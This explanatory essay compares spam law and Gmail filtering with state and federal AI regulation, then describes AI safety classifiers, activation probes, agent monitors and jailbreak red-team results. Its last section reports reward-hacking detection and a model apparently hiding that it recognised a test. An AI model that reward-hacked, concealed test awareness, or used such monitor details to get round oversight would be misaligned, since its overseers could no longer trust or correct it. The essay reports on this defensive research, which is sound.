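The complaint limit goes furthest beyond the CAN-SPAM Act. A company that sends 5,000 messages breaks the limit if 15 recipients mark them as spam, even if the messages are truthful and legal. Google warns that delivery starts to suffer above a rate of 0.1 percent, which is five people. Opponents of the Act had complained that it made honest but unwanted advertising legitimate. Gmail's rule lets recipients punish such advertising, although Google chose how many complaints it takes.

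The limit is an imperfect measure of what people want. Few people report a message that is already in their spam folder, so a sender may have a low complaint rate only because Gmail filters most of its mail. The RNC argued in its lawsuit that its rate was within Google's suggested limits. This is some evidence that its subscribers did not object to its emails, but filtering may also have kept the rate low.

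Google can enforce its rules far more easily than the FTC can enforce the Act. The FTC has to identify a spammer, win a case and then try to collect the money, while Google only has to refuse the next message. Google introduced its penalties gradually. Senders who failed the authentication rules first got temporary errors on a small share of their mail, with a code explaining the problem, and Google planned to start rejecting messages in April 2024. *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026) reports that the rules have not changed since then, but that Gmail has been stepping up rejections since November 2025. Microsoft has enforced its own rules for Outlook since May 2025.

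Unauthenticated mail fell 75 percent after Google's simpler 2022 rule, which suggests that such demands work. No measured change in bulk senders' behavior after the CAN-SPAM Act took effect was as large. But the figure is Google's own, and spammers can authenticate their mail too, so it does not show that spam fell by a similar amount.

Google also controls what happens when a sender thinks Google has made a mistake. Bulk senders can ask for "mitigation", meaning help with a delivery problem, only if they meet all of Google's requirements. A sender whose complaint rate goes above 0.3 percent loses this option until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row. So if malicious or careless complaints pushed an honest sender over the limit, it would lose access to help when it needed it.

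### The dispute over political email

Political fundraising has become the main test of whether anyone can hold mailbox providers to account. The CAN-SPAM Act generally does not cover fundraising emails, because asking for a campaign donation is not commercial advertising. Gmail's private rules therefore matter much more to political senders than the federal law.

Republicans' best-known evidence of bias comes from a North Carolina State University study. According to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*, the RNC's complaint cited the study's finding that Gmail marked about 68 percent of Republican campaign emails as spam, compared with 8 percent of Democratic ones. The researchers repeatedly rejected the RNC's interpretation of this gap. They had used new accounts, so Gmail had little chance to learn what each user wanted. They also found that all three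 services they tested leaned left or right to some degree, though Gmail leaned the most.

A gap like this can arise without any political motive. Goldman (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter*, argues that all filters are "biased", since their purpose is to treat some messages worse than others, and that Republican emails may have looked more like spam. That would answer the charge of bad faith, but a campaign could still have lost donations because of a filter's mistake.

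The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, dismissed a Republican complaint that Google had in effect helped Democrats. In August 2025, the *New York Post* reported that Gmail was putting warning banners on emails with links to WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, then sent the chief executive of Google's parent company a letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (Ferguson, 2025). He warned that treating similar messages differently for political reasons might be an unfair or deceptive practice, because consumers expect to hear from the candidates they choose. The FTC had urged the industry twenty years earlier to combine authentication with reputation systems, and its chairman was now threatening a provider over the results of such a system.

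Google replied that its filters "apply equally" to all senders regardless of ideology, according to TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters*. More useful evidence came from companies with no stake in Gmail. Koli-Lõks, an Estonian firm that runs bait addresses, told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed's emails reached those addresses far more often than emails from ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. The number from WinRed rose almost fourfold in the last week of July 2025. Raymond Dijkxhoorn, who runs the blocklist SURBL, saw the same pattern. He said SURBL considered only whether a message arrived at addresses that had never signed up for it, regardless of whether it was political or selling Viagra.

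When WinRed asked SURBL why it had flagged some of WinRed's domains, Dijkxhoorn suggested likely causes. He said WinRed's only answer was "You are interfering with U.S. elections". WinRed did not respond to the site's request for comment.

The messages sent to bait addresses are a good explanation for at least some of the filtering. But the data is a count of messages, so part of the difference between platforms could reflect how much mail each one sent. Some of the bait domains also once belonged to real organisations, so a message to one of them may have come from an old mailing list rather than a bought one. The data is also from 2025, so it cannot explain what Gmail did to the RNC in 2022.

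*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026), a *New York Post* story, describes a later attempt by university researchers Cameron Ellis (Iowa) and Lars Powell (Alabama) to measure the donations lost to filtering. They examined two periods in 2025 when WinRed's emails were not reaching inboxes. From February to April, the problem affected only Outlook, where first-time donations fell 83 percent below normal. From 30 June to 15 September, they fell 75 percent below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The researchers estimated that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations, worth $117 million.

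The estimate works out to about $820 for each missing donation. That is high for a first gift by email, so it presumably includes later gifts from the same people, which are harder to predict. Even a much smaller loss would be serious, since the three main national Republican committees together raised $377 million that year.

The second period ended when Google stopped using a popular blocklist, which the *Post* said was wrongly flagging the emails. If donations fell at three competing companies at once, a shared source of information about senders is a more likely cause than political hostility at Google. But then whoever runs such a list can affect a national party's income.

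Google dropped the blocklist 18 days after Ferguson's letter. The letter may have influenced the decision, but Republican consultants had been complaining to Google directly since June. Ferguson had warned only that such conduct "could lead to an FTC investigation". Press reports on the dispute a year later mentioned the failed lawsuit and the FEC's dismissal but no FTC case.

Google prompted that coverage by launching a new programme for political senders on 8 September 2026, two months before the midterm elections. Campaigns and committees can register to become "verified senders". *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that they must be on file with the FEC or a state or local election authority, pass identity and background checks by a nonprofit called Campaign Verify, and keep complaints below 0.3 percent over 14 days. Google tested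 an earlier version in 2022, ended it in early 2023, and said that the RNC never signed up for it.

Reactions did not divide neatly by party. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), the Democratic strategist Kenneth Pennington called the programme a "VIP lane" and blamed it on Republican pressure. Other Democrats feared that it would help "scam PACs", political committees that spend little of what they raise on campaigns. The Republican strategist Amanda Elliott thought it might reveal whether Republican emails had gone to spam because of bias or poor practices. Spam Resource's *Google Resurrects Its Verified Political Sender Program* (2026) described the conditions as reasonable on paper, but raised concerns about lax enforcement and reserved judgement for perhaps a whole campaign cycle.

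Google had won in the Ninth Circuit seven months before it announced the programme, so no court was forcing it to help political senders. It described the programme as a follow-up to the pilot and said it would connect people with emails they wanted. If Pennington is right about the pressure, a mailbox provider answers only to people with enough political power to worry it. A local charity whose newsletter goes missing lacks the influence to get the chairman of the FTC to write a letter.

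### Who can challenge a filter

Gamba and colleagues argue that this imbalance goes back to how the industry learned to stop spam. In the early years, volunteers ran the main blocklists, and any mail server operator could take part. The criteria were fairly open, listed senders could ask for removal, and people argued in public about who belonged on the lists. Some lists blocked whole ranges of internet addresses and cut off entire regions or providers, which critics called "digital redlining". But people outside the largest companies could see these faults and object to them.

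As botnets made spam more varied from the mid-2000s, providers relied more on classifiers, which needed data that only the largest companies had. Much of the discussion about standards moved to the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry forum that restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings. Inboxes got much better over this period, but according to Gamba and colleagues, the organised ability to challenge filtering decisions collapsed.

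They call this process "depoliticization", meaning that a choice about whose interests a system should serve comes to look like a technical detail, which leaves the people it affects with no obvious place to object. They identify three conditions for keeping such choices open to challenge: outsiders can observe what is going on, they have infrastructure that the dominant company does not control, and there is a formal way to contest decisions.

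Gamba and colleagues use ad blocking as a contrasting example. Volunteers maintain EasyList, a public list of rules for recognising advertisements, and anyone who disagrees with it can copy and change it. When Google limited what extensions could do in its Chrome browser, the list survived, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin kept working fully on Firefox. Gamba and colleagues conclude that good technical performance does not require central control.

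This example is weaker evidence about email than about advertising, because anyone who opens a web page can see where its advertisements come from, whereas the best evidence about spam is in private mailboxes. Publishing a filter's rules also helps spammers much more than advertisers, because spammers can quickly send the same message from a new domain. Gamba and colleagues concede that whether inboxes could have improved without the loss of organised challenge is "a causal question the cases do not settle". They also accept that an arms race won by better classifiers is a natural explanation for what happened to spam filtering.

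Gamba and colleagues may overstate how completely the older system disappeared. Blocklists were still important enough in 2025 for one to feature in a dispute over millions of dollars in donations. Google also gives bulk senders more information than a purely secret system would, through its error codes and a website where they can check their complaint rates. Senders can learn from an error code that authentication failed, but not why the classifier still puts their newsletter in the spam folder after they have passed every check. Gamba and colleagues are right that smaller senders often struggle to find out.

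Mailbox providers could be held partly accountable without revealing their filters' rules. A regulator or an independent body could repeat Lyris's newsletter test across many types of sender and publish the error rates, and spammers would learn little from them. It could also require a person to review a limited number of appeals from established senders, which would cost far less than offering appeals to everyone, as the Texas law promises. Proposals to license private bodies to check AI developers raise a similar question about who would check those bodies.

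Gamba and colleagues see the pattern starting again with AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Their example is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to other software and services. The AI company Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it within months. In December 2025 Anthropic gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body.

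The protocol is more open than M3AAWG. Its text is public, anyone can propose a change, and its maintainers publish notes of their meetings. But a board of companies controls the foundation's budget, strategic investments and membership rules. The board includes Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Groups representing users have no seats on it, and people harmed by a decision have no formal way to challenge it. The protocol also determines what agents can connect to and which data they can use, so its designers affect much more than safety.

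The volunteer blocklists had run for eight years before M3AAWG was founded, so people had time to develop an open way of arguing about spam. By contrast, the companies behind the Model Context Protocol set up its governing body about a year after releasing it. Gamba and colleagues therefore want users' representatives to get formal standing, and a way to challenge decisions that harm users, while the protocol is still easy to change.

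## Federal override of state law: spam in 2003 and AI today

People who dislike how a private company filters their mail can ask their state legislature for help. Congress removed most of that option for spam in 2003, when the CAN-SPAM Act overrode much of the spam legislation that 36 states had passed. Coyne argues in Issues in Science and Technology that the federal government is about to do the same with AI and will regret it.

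### What the 2003 Act displaced

The Act overrides any state rule that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", unless the rule prohibits "falsity or deception". Ford sorted the state laws by type and worked out how this clause affected each. Many states had several of these rules, so the state counts for each type overlap.

| Type of state rule | States | Effect of the Act, on Ford's reading |
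|---|---|---|
| Ban on false routing details, subject lines or domain names | 32 | Survived |
| Label in the subject line (in four states, only for adult material) | 22 | Displaced |
| Opt-out | 21 | Displaced by the federal opt-out rule |
| Sender's contact details | 15 | Displaced by the federal postal address rule |
| Ban on selling software that forges routing details | 15 | Survived |
| Ban on breaking an internet provider's spam policy | 9 | Survived |
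| Opt-in | 2 | Displaced |

The nine states that banned breaches of a provider's policy had given a private company's rules the force of law. Ford doubted that these laws would achieve much, because they did not help against spam from foreign or hijacked computers.

The clause does not mention enforcement, so it was unclear whether private suits could continue in the 26 states that allowed them. In Washington State, for example, a recipient could claim at least $500 for each commercial email with a misleading subject line or a disguised origin. A spammer who sent one such message to 10,000 residents risked $5 million in claims. Ford argued that these suits could continue, because Congress had kept the ban on deception and was unlikely to have wanted a ban that nobody could enforce. Seltzer (2003), in *Can CAN-SPAM Put a Dent in Spam?*, also thought they might survive, and noted that Microsoft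 had relied on claims of deception when it sued several large spammers under Washington's law that June.

But Ford was proposing a reading for courts to adopt, and many in the industry assumed the opposite. The email marketing firm Lyris told customers that the Act overrode all state email laws.

### The case for one rule and the case against

Ron Wyden, one of the Act's main sponsors, told the Senate that email does not respect state borders, so "a state-by-state patchwork of rules makes no sense". The Senate committee that recommended the bill pointed out that a telephone number reveals roughly where its owner lives but an email address does not, so a sender could not tell which state's law applied. This made labeling awkward, because Arkansas required sexual advertising to carry "adv:adult" at the start of the subject line, while Alaska required "ADV:ADLT".

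Ford accepted that senders needed consistent duties but pointed out that they did not need uniform enforcement. If recipients can sue in one state and only the attorney general can sue in another, an honest company can still follow the same rules in both. Congress could therefore have standardised the duties and explicitly let each state decide who could sue.

Ford objected more broadly that Congress had "cut off the states' ability to experiment" before anyone knew what worked. Ford also admitted that too many inconsistent state laws might hamper the federal government.

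Coyne is more suspicious of companies' motives, arguing that they complain about inconsistent state laws when those laws become strict or expensive. The timing in 2003 fits her account. California's opt-in law, which allowed damages of $1,000 per message, was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. The CAN-SPAM Act took effect the same day and displaced the opt-in rule, so the rule was never tested in the country's most populous state.

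### Whether the state laws would have worked

State spam laws had a poor record before Congress intervened. Most states already had a spam law in 2003, when spam grew to more than half of all email. Ford concluded that neither the state laws nor the federal CAN-SPAM Act had been very effective.

After 2004, state attorneys general could still punish forged routing details and misleading subject lines, which were typical of the worst spam, yet fraudulent spam continued. Preemption therefore explains little of the failure to stop fraud. Congress mainly removed state rules about truthful advertising, such as labeling and opt-in requirements, which would have affected companies that obey the law. Losing those rules may have made little difference, because labels had worked badly and opt-in rules seem to have had little effect abroad.

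If the Act weakened something valuable, it was most likely the private right of action, whose survival was in doubt. Ford thought recipients were probably the best enforcers because they suffered most, while internet providers had too little reason to sue. Studies at the time traced most spam to 200 or fewer servers in the United States, which made the problem look manageable.

But Ford had already noticed why that might change. The MyDoom worm of January 2004 installed a mail server on each computer it infected, so anyone who traced the spam would find an innocent owner. Hijacked computers soon became a major source of spam. Recipients could have sued the merchant instead, because card payments reveal who gets the money. Ford thought this would fail if the merchant was abroad, and the spam trade did come to rely on foreign banks. More private lawsuits would probably have deterred American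 merchants from hiring spammers, but would have done little about the hijacked computers.

Coyne concedes that the states might never have found a "silver bullet". She also blames weaknesses in the federal law, including that it gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce it. More interestingly, she claims that after 2003 the campaigners dispersed and people came to believe that no government could control spam. That may be partly true, but people also stop demanding laws against a problem they no longer see, and by then filters were hiding most spam.

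### The state AI laws

Coyne's comparison is easiest to test on state laws about the most capable AI models, known as "frontier" models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes. They must normally report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect at the start of 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for a report. Illinois has a third such law, SB 315.

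These laws differ crucially from the state spam laws because they cover only a few companies, which the state can easily find. State law could do little to fraudulent spammers, so overriding it did little harm. Overriding the frontier laws without replacing them could do much more, even though they mostly require companies to publish and report information and would not by themselves stop a dangerous release.

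The patchwork argument is also weaker for AI. No subject line could start with both "adv:adult" and "ADV:ADLT", but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours can usually meet both states' deadlines. A better argument for a national rule is that developers release the same model everywhere, so California's legislature in effect makes policy for people who cannot vote there.

Some people would prefer that neither level of government write special rules. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* argues that general laws on fraud, contracts and injury can handle new technology, and that early statutes tend to protect established companies. It cites Mississippi's age checks for social media, which led the small network Bluesky to stop operating in the state. The frontier laws largely avoid this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with very large revenues. General law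 did little against fraudulent spam when nobody could find the sender, even though fraud was illegal long before 2003. AI developers are easy to find, but injury claims usually come after the harm, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

### Attempts to override them

The first major attempt to override state AI laws offered nothing in return. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz backed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a large budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That November, Republicans were looking for another bill that could carry similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

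President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order pressures states instead. It makes their eligibility for certain federal broadband grants depend on repealing AI laws that the administration considers "onerous", and it told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Trump justified the order by citing a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Coyne found the word "patchwork" in submissions to the White House from OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce. She also quotes Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, who replied that "federal preemption is itself a form of regulation".

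If events had stopped there, AI would have been a worse case than spam, since the CAN-SPAM Act at least replaced the state rules it removed with some federal ones. But the 2026 proposals offer much more.

| Measure | State law it would displace | What it would put in its place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium (2025) | Most AI regulation, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it |
| Executive Order 14365 (December 2025) | None directly | Nothing binding on developers | Signed |
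| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Rules on developing AI models, for three years | National rules, including some on catastrophic risk | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Frontier rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | Audits, continuing outside checks, emergency orders | In committee |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | State AI laws, extent unclear | Duty of care, power to block models | Under negotiation |
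| Anthropic draft (October 2026) | Some state AI laws | Outside evaluators, power to block models through a court | Under revision |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper wrote that this could displace all three frontier laws and several others. Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

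Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". Weighing a bill's protections against its preemption in this way is more useful than asking whether it preempts state law at all, because Congress can reasonably take a power from the states if the national rule protects people better.

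### What the FRONTIER Act would change

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the earlier framework, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). They still wanted to avoid a "patchwork" but had narrowed the preemption considerably.

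The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of law the bill targets. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. State rules on AI in hiring or health care, which Coyne gives as examples of local experiments, would mostly survive. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive too, since it is not among the listed subjects.

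In exchange, the bill would impose duties that grow with the size of the company:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would also need a public safety framework and an annual independent audit.
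- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a government licence, to check continuously whether its precautions are good enough.

Each violation of these rules could cost up to $1 million per day. In 2005, the FTC could seek up to $11,000 per violation of the CAN-SPAM Act, but it struggled to find most of the violators.

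*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, to which the model materially contributes in one of several listed ways. A provisional suspension order takes effect as soon as the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The company can request a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, but generally cannot go to court until a final order replaces it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after examining the facts again. An order can also stop the company from using the model internally.

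State attorneys general could enforce the developers' duties, as they can enforce the CAN-SPAM Act. They would normally have to notify the US Attorney General first, and a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. The bill would also displace some ordinary state injury law. If a licensed verification organisation approved a model that later caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the organisation only in federal court, only over death or serious injury, and only for wilful misconduct, not negligence.

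On paper, the FRONTIER Act would replace three state laws with a stronger federal one, whereas the CAN-SPAM Act replaced the strictest state laws with a weaker one. But Ford's point about experiments still applies, because nobody yet knows which safety duties work, and a state that thought of a better kind of audit could not require it. The June draft would have returned that power to the states after three years, but the summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date. Congress has kept the opt-out rule for spam for more than twenty years, so it would be unwise to count on it to revisit a weak AI rule unless an expiry date forces it to.

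LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

The Senate negotiators are Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to try to prevent catastrophes when they design their products. The government could also block a model it considered unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and that Klobuchar insisted developers work with government experts. The senators had not published a text by mid-September, so it was impossible to tell how much state law the bill would override.

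The AI company Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, and *Politico* published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

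These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the procedure is quite different. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model before defending the decision. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a court before it could block anything, and evaluators would need no licence. If a model were about to cause a catastrophe, whether the government could act before going to court could matter more than how the law defines the risk.

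Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few interested congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted this reply and answered that a draft in circulation still shows what a company would accept. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the section on state laws, whose wording it called "not precise enough".

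This episode supports Coyne better than the FRONTIER Act does. As in 2003, an industry was trying to shape the federal law it would have to obey, and the draft would have displaced state rules while setting a high threshold for federal action. Critics also attacked the 2003 bill before it passed, but this time the company agreed within days to rewrite the part on state laws.

### Powers that spam law never had

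Hashim's comparison with "now" matters because the federal government can already do more about AI than it could about spam. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

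Under the CAN-SPAM Act, the FTC could act only after a spammer had sent the messages, and then it had to find the spammer. The Commerce Department, by contrast, took two of the world's leading AI products off the market in a single day because it knew whom to contact.

The European Union also has stronger tools for regulating AI than anyone had for spam. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. An American AI company that sells to Europeans could lose that business if it breaks the rules, whereas Europe's opt-in rules for email had little effect on foreign spammers with no business there.

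The American system is powerful, but it is hard to hold to account. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders could not tell what a model had to do to pass. This resembles the complaint about Gmail's filter, except that here the government decides what gets through. The FRONTIER Act would make the government's power clearer and easier to hold to account by requiring written reasons, deadlines and reports to Congress. But it would also narrow that power, which is now flexible, by making the Act's emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

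Neither version can do much about a model that anyone can download. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified copies of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone abroad with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it. AI law faces the same difficulty with those users as spam law.

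### Labels on AI election ads

Labelling rules are the part of AI law that most resembles the old state spam laws, and they seem to be failing again in the 2026 midterm elections. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI. More than 70 percent did not disclose the use of AI, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

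Unlike the spammers who ignored the CAN-SPAM Act, most of these campaigns were probably not breaking a law. No federal law requires a campaign to disclose that it used AI in an ad. Just over half the states have laws on AI in elections, and these typically cover only realistic, deceptive depictions of a candidate, often only in the last weeks before a vote. The 220 videos include any that used AI, even as a substitute for stock footage, a use these laws would not normally cover.

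Even a blatant deepfake may not need a label. One of the ads showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave. Texas has had a law against deceptive election deepfakes since 2019, but it bans them instead of requiring a label, and it applies only to videos published within 30 days of an election.

The 70 percent figure therefore mostly reflects what campaigns do when they are free to choose, so it can't be used to estimate how many would disobey a clear legal duty. Campaigns are much easier to find than spammers, since federal law already requires their ads to state who paid. In that respect they are more like the large online shops, most of which put a postal address in their emails once the law required it. Most official campaigns would probably label their AI ads if they faced a real penalty for not doing so. But an anonymous account posting the same deepfake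 would have no more reason to label it than a spammer had to write "ADV" in a subject line.

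## How AI safety filters work compared with spam filters

AI safety filters use similar technology to spam filters and, like them, can stop someone no regulator could identify. But they work under much less favourable conditions, because they mostly restrain a company's own customers, or the AI model itself, whereas spam filters protect a company's customers from strangers.

### Where each tool sits

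AI companies can remove dangerous material from the training data before they train a model. This usually reduces the information the model can provide on a subject, though it may infer some of what was removed from related material. Spam filtering has no equivalent, because mailbox providers have no influence over what spammers know.

The next tool is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests until it usually does so. The refusals then come from the model rather than a separate program. Attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway.

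Classifiers are the AI safety filters most similar to Gmail's content filter. They are separate programs that read the user's request, the model's answer or both. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier, labels each request safe or unsafe and gives the most likely type of violation. The company using it can then block the request, redirect it or have someone review it.

AI agents need further checks because they do more than write text. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web. A filter that reads only the outgoing email will miss confidential data that leaves through the browser. OpenAI therefore monitors everything its GPT-6 Astra model does with tools, which takes significant computing power, according to *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa,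 2026). Some monitors block an action before it happens, and others review the records afterwards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the two kinds separately because a review may come too late to prevent the harm.

The newest monitors examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses internally to represent whatever it is processing. A probe is a small program trained to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany a certain kind of behaviour. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when an agent is cheating on a task. Goodfire sells tools of this kind.

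Another method translates the activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description kept more of the information. When they used the method to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested without saying so.

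### One request, step by step

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes in detail how Anthropic tries to stop people from using Claude to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suppose a chemistry student asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 why a certain pesticide is poisonous.

As Claude reads the question and writes its answer, a probe scores each token (a word or part of a word) by multiplying each number in Claude's activations by a learned weight and adding up the results. This takes almost no extra computation, because Claude has already computed the activations. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate small language model reading the same text would need about 8 billion.

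The probe averages its scores over recent tokens, so one alarming word does not end the conversation. If the average stays below a threshold, the student gets the answer with no further checks. Otherwise, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a small version of Claude trained for this task. This happened to about 5.5 percent of exchanges in a month of real traffic. The second classifier reads the question and answer together because an answer can look innocent without the question.

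The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × second classifier's score

Both scores are logarithms of odds, so a positive score means the exchange is probably harmful and a negative score means it is probably harmless. If the probe's score is 2 and the second classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25. With a threshold of 0, the student would get the answer. Combining the scores works better than using either alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The gain would be much smaller if the two signals mostly repeated each other, like the overlapping words that mislead a naive Bayes filter.

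An AI company does not know which requests are misuse, so it cannot choose the threshold by checking how much real misuse each setting would stop. In their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues instead decided how many refusals they would accept. They ran their classifiers on a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations and set the threshold to refuse 0.1 percent of them. With 100,000 conversations, the threshold would sit just below the 100th highest score. The threshold for the first check can be much lower, since crossing it only leads to a second check. In an earlier version of the system, they set it low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from past tests.

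Mailbox providers can refuse most spam without reading it, but Anthropic's probe has to examine every exchange.

### What the tests found

Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind, from early 2025, cut the success rate of a set of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent with refusal training alone to 4.4 percent. Those attempts were designed as attacks, so refusal training probably does much better against people who simply ask. The classifiers also increased the computing power needed by 23.7 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

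Cunningham and colleagues then compared four designs by paying people to attack each one. The testers had to find one way of asking that would work on eight questions about weapons. In the table, an attack counts as a serious gap if, for more than five of the questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious gaps found | Real traffic refused |
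|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that safety filters now need less computing power. The newest design adds only about 1 percent to the computation, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa. They are designing a chip, not yet built, that they expect to run a small safety classifier in a millisecond or less.

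The evidence on security is weaker. Testers found one serious gap in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the first design's rate. That is encouraging, but it could be partly luck, and the differences between the last three designs are too small to mean much.

Attackers have defeated filters like these. Testers found four attacks on the first design that worked on all eight questions, and one on the second. Experts outside the paid programme also found attacks on the third design that worked on every question, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found such an attack on the newest design in 1,736 hours of testing.

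Even a successful attack can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues examined two attacks that reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2 percent to 49 and 32.3 percent. Spammers face a similar problem when they misspell words to get past a filter, because customers find the advertisement harder to read. But the two attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts, so an attacker may well find one that reduces it less.

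The refusal rate of 0.05 percent, or one request in 2,000, comes from December 2025, when Anthropic ran the newest design on real requests to see what it would refuse. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false positive rate must be lower.

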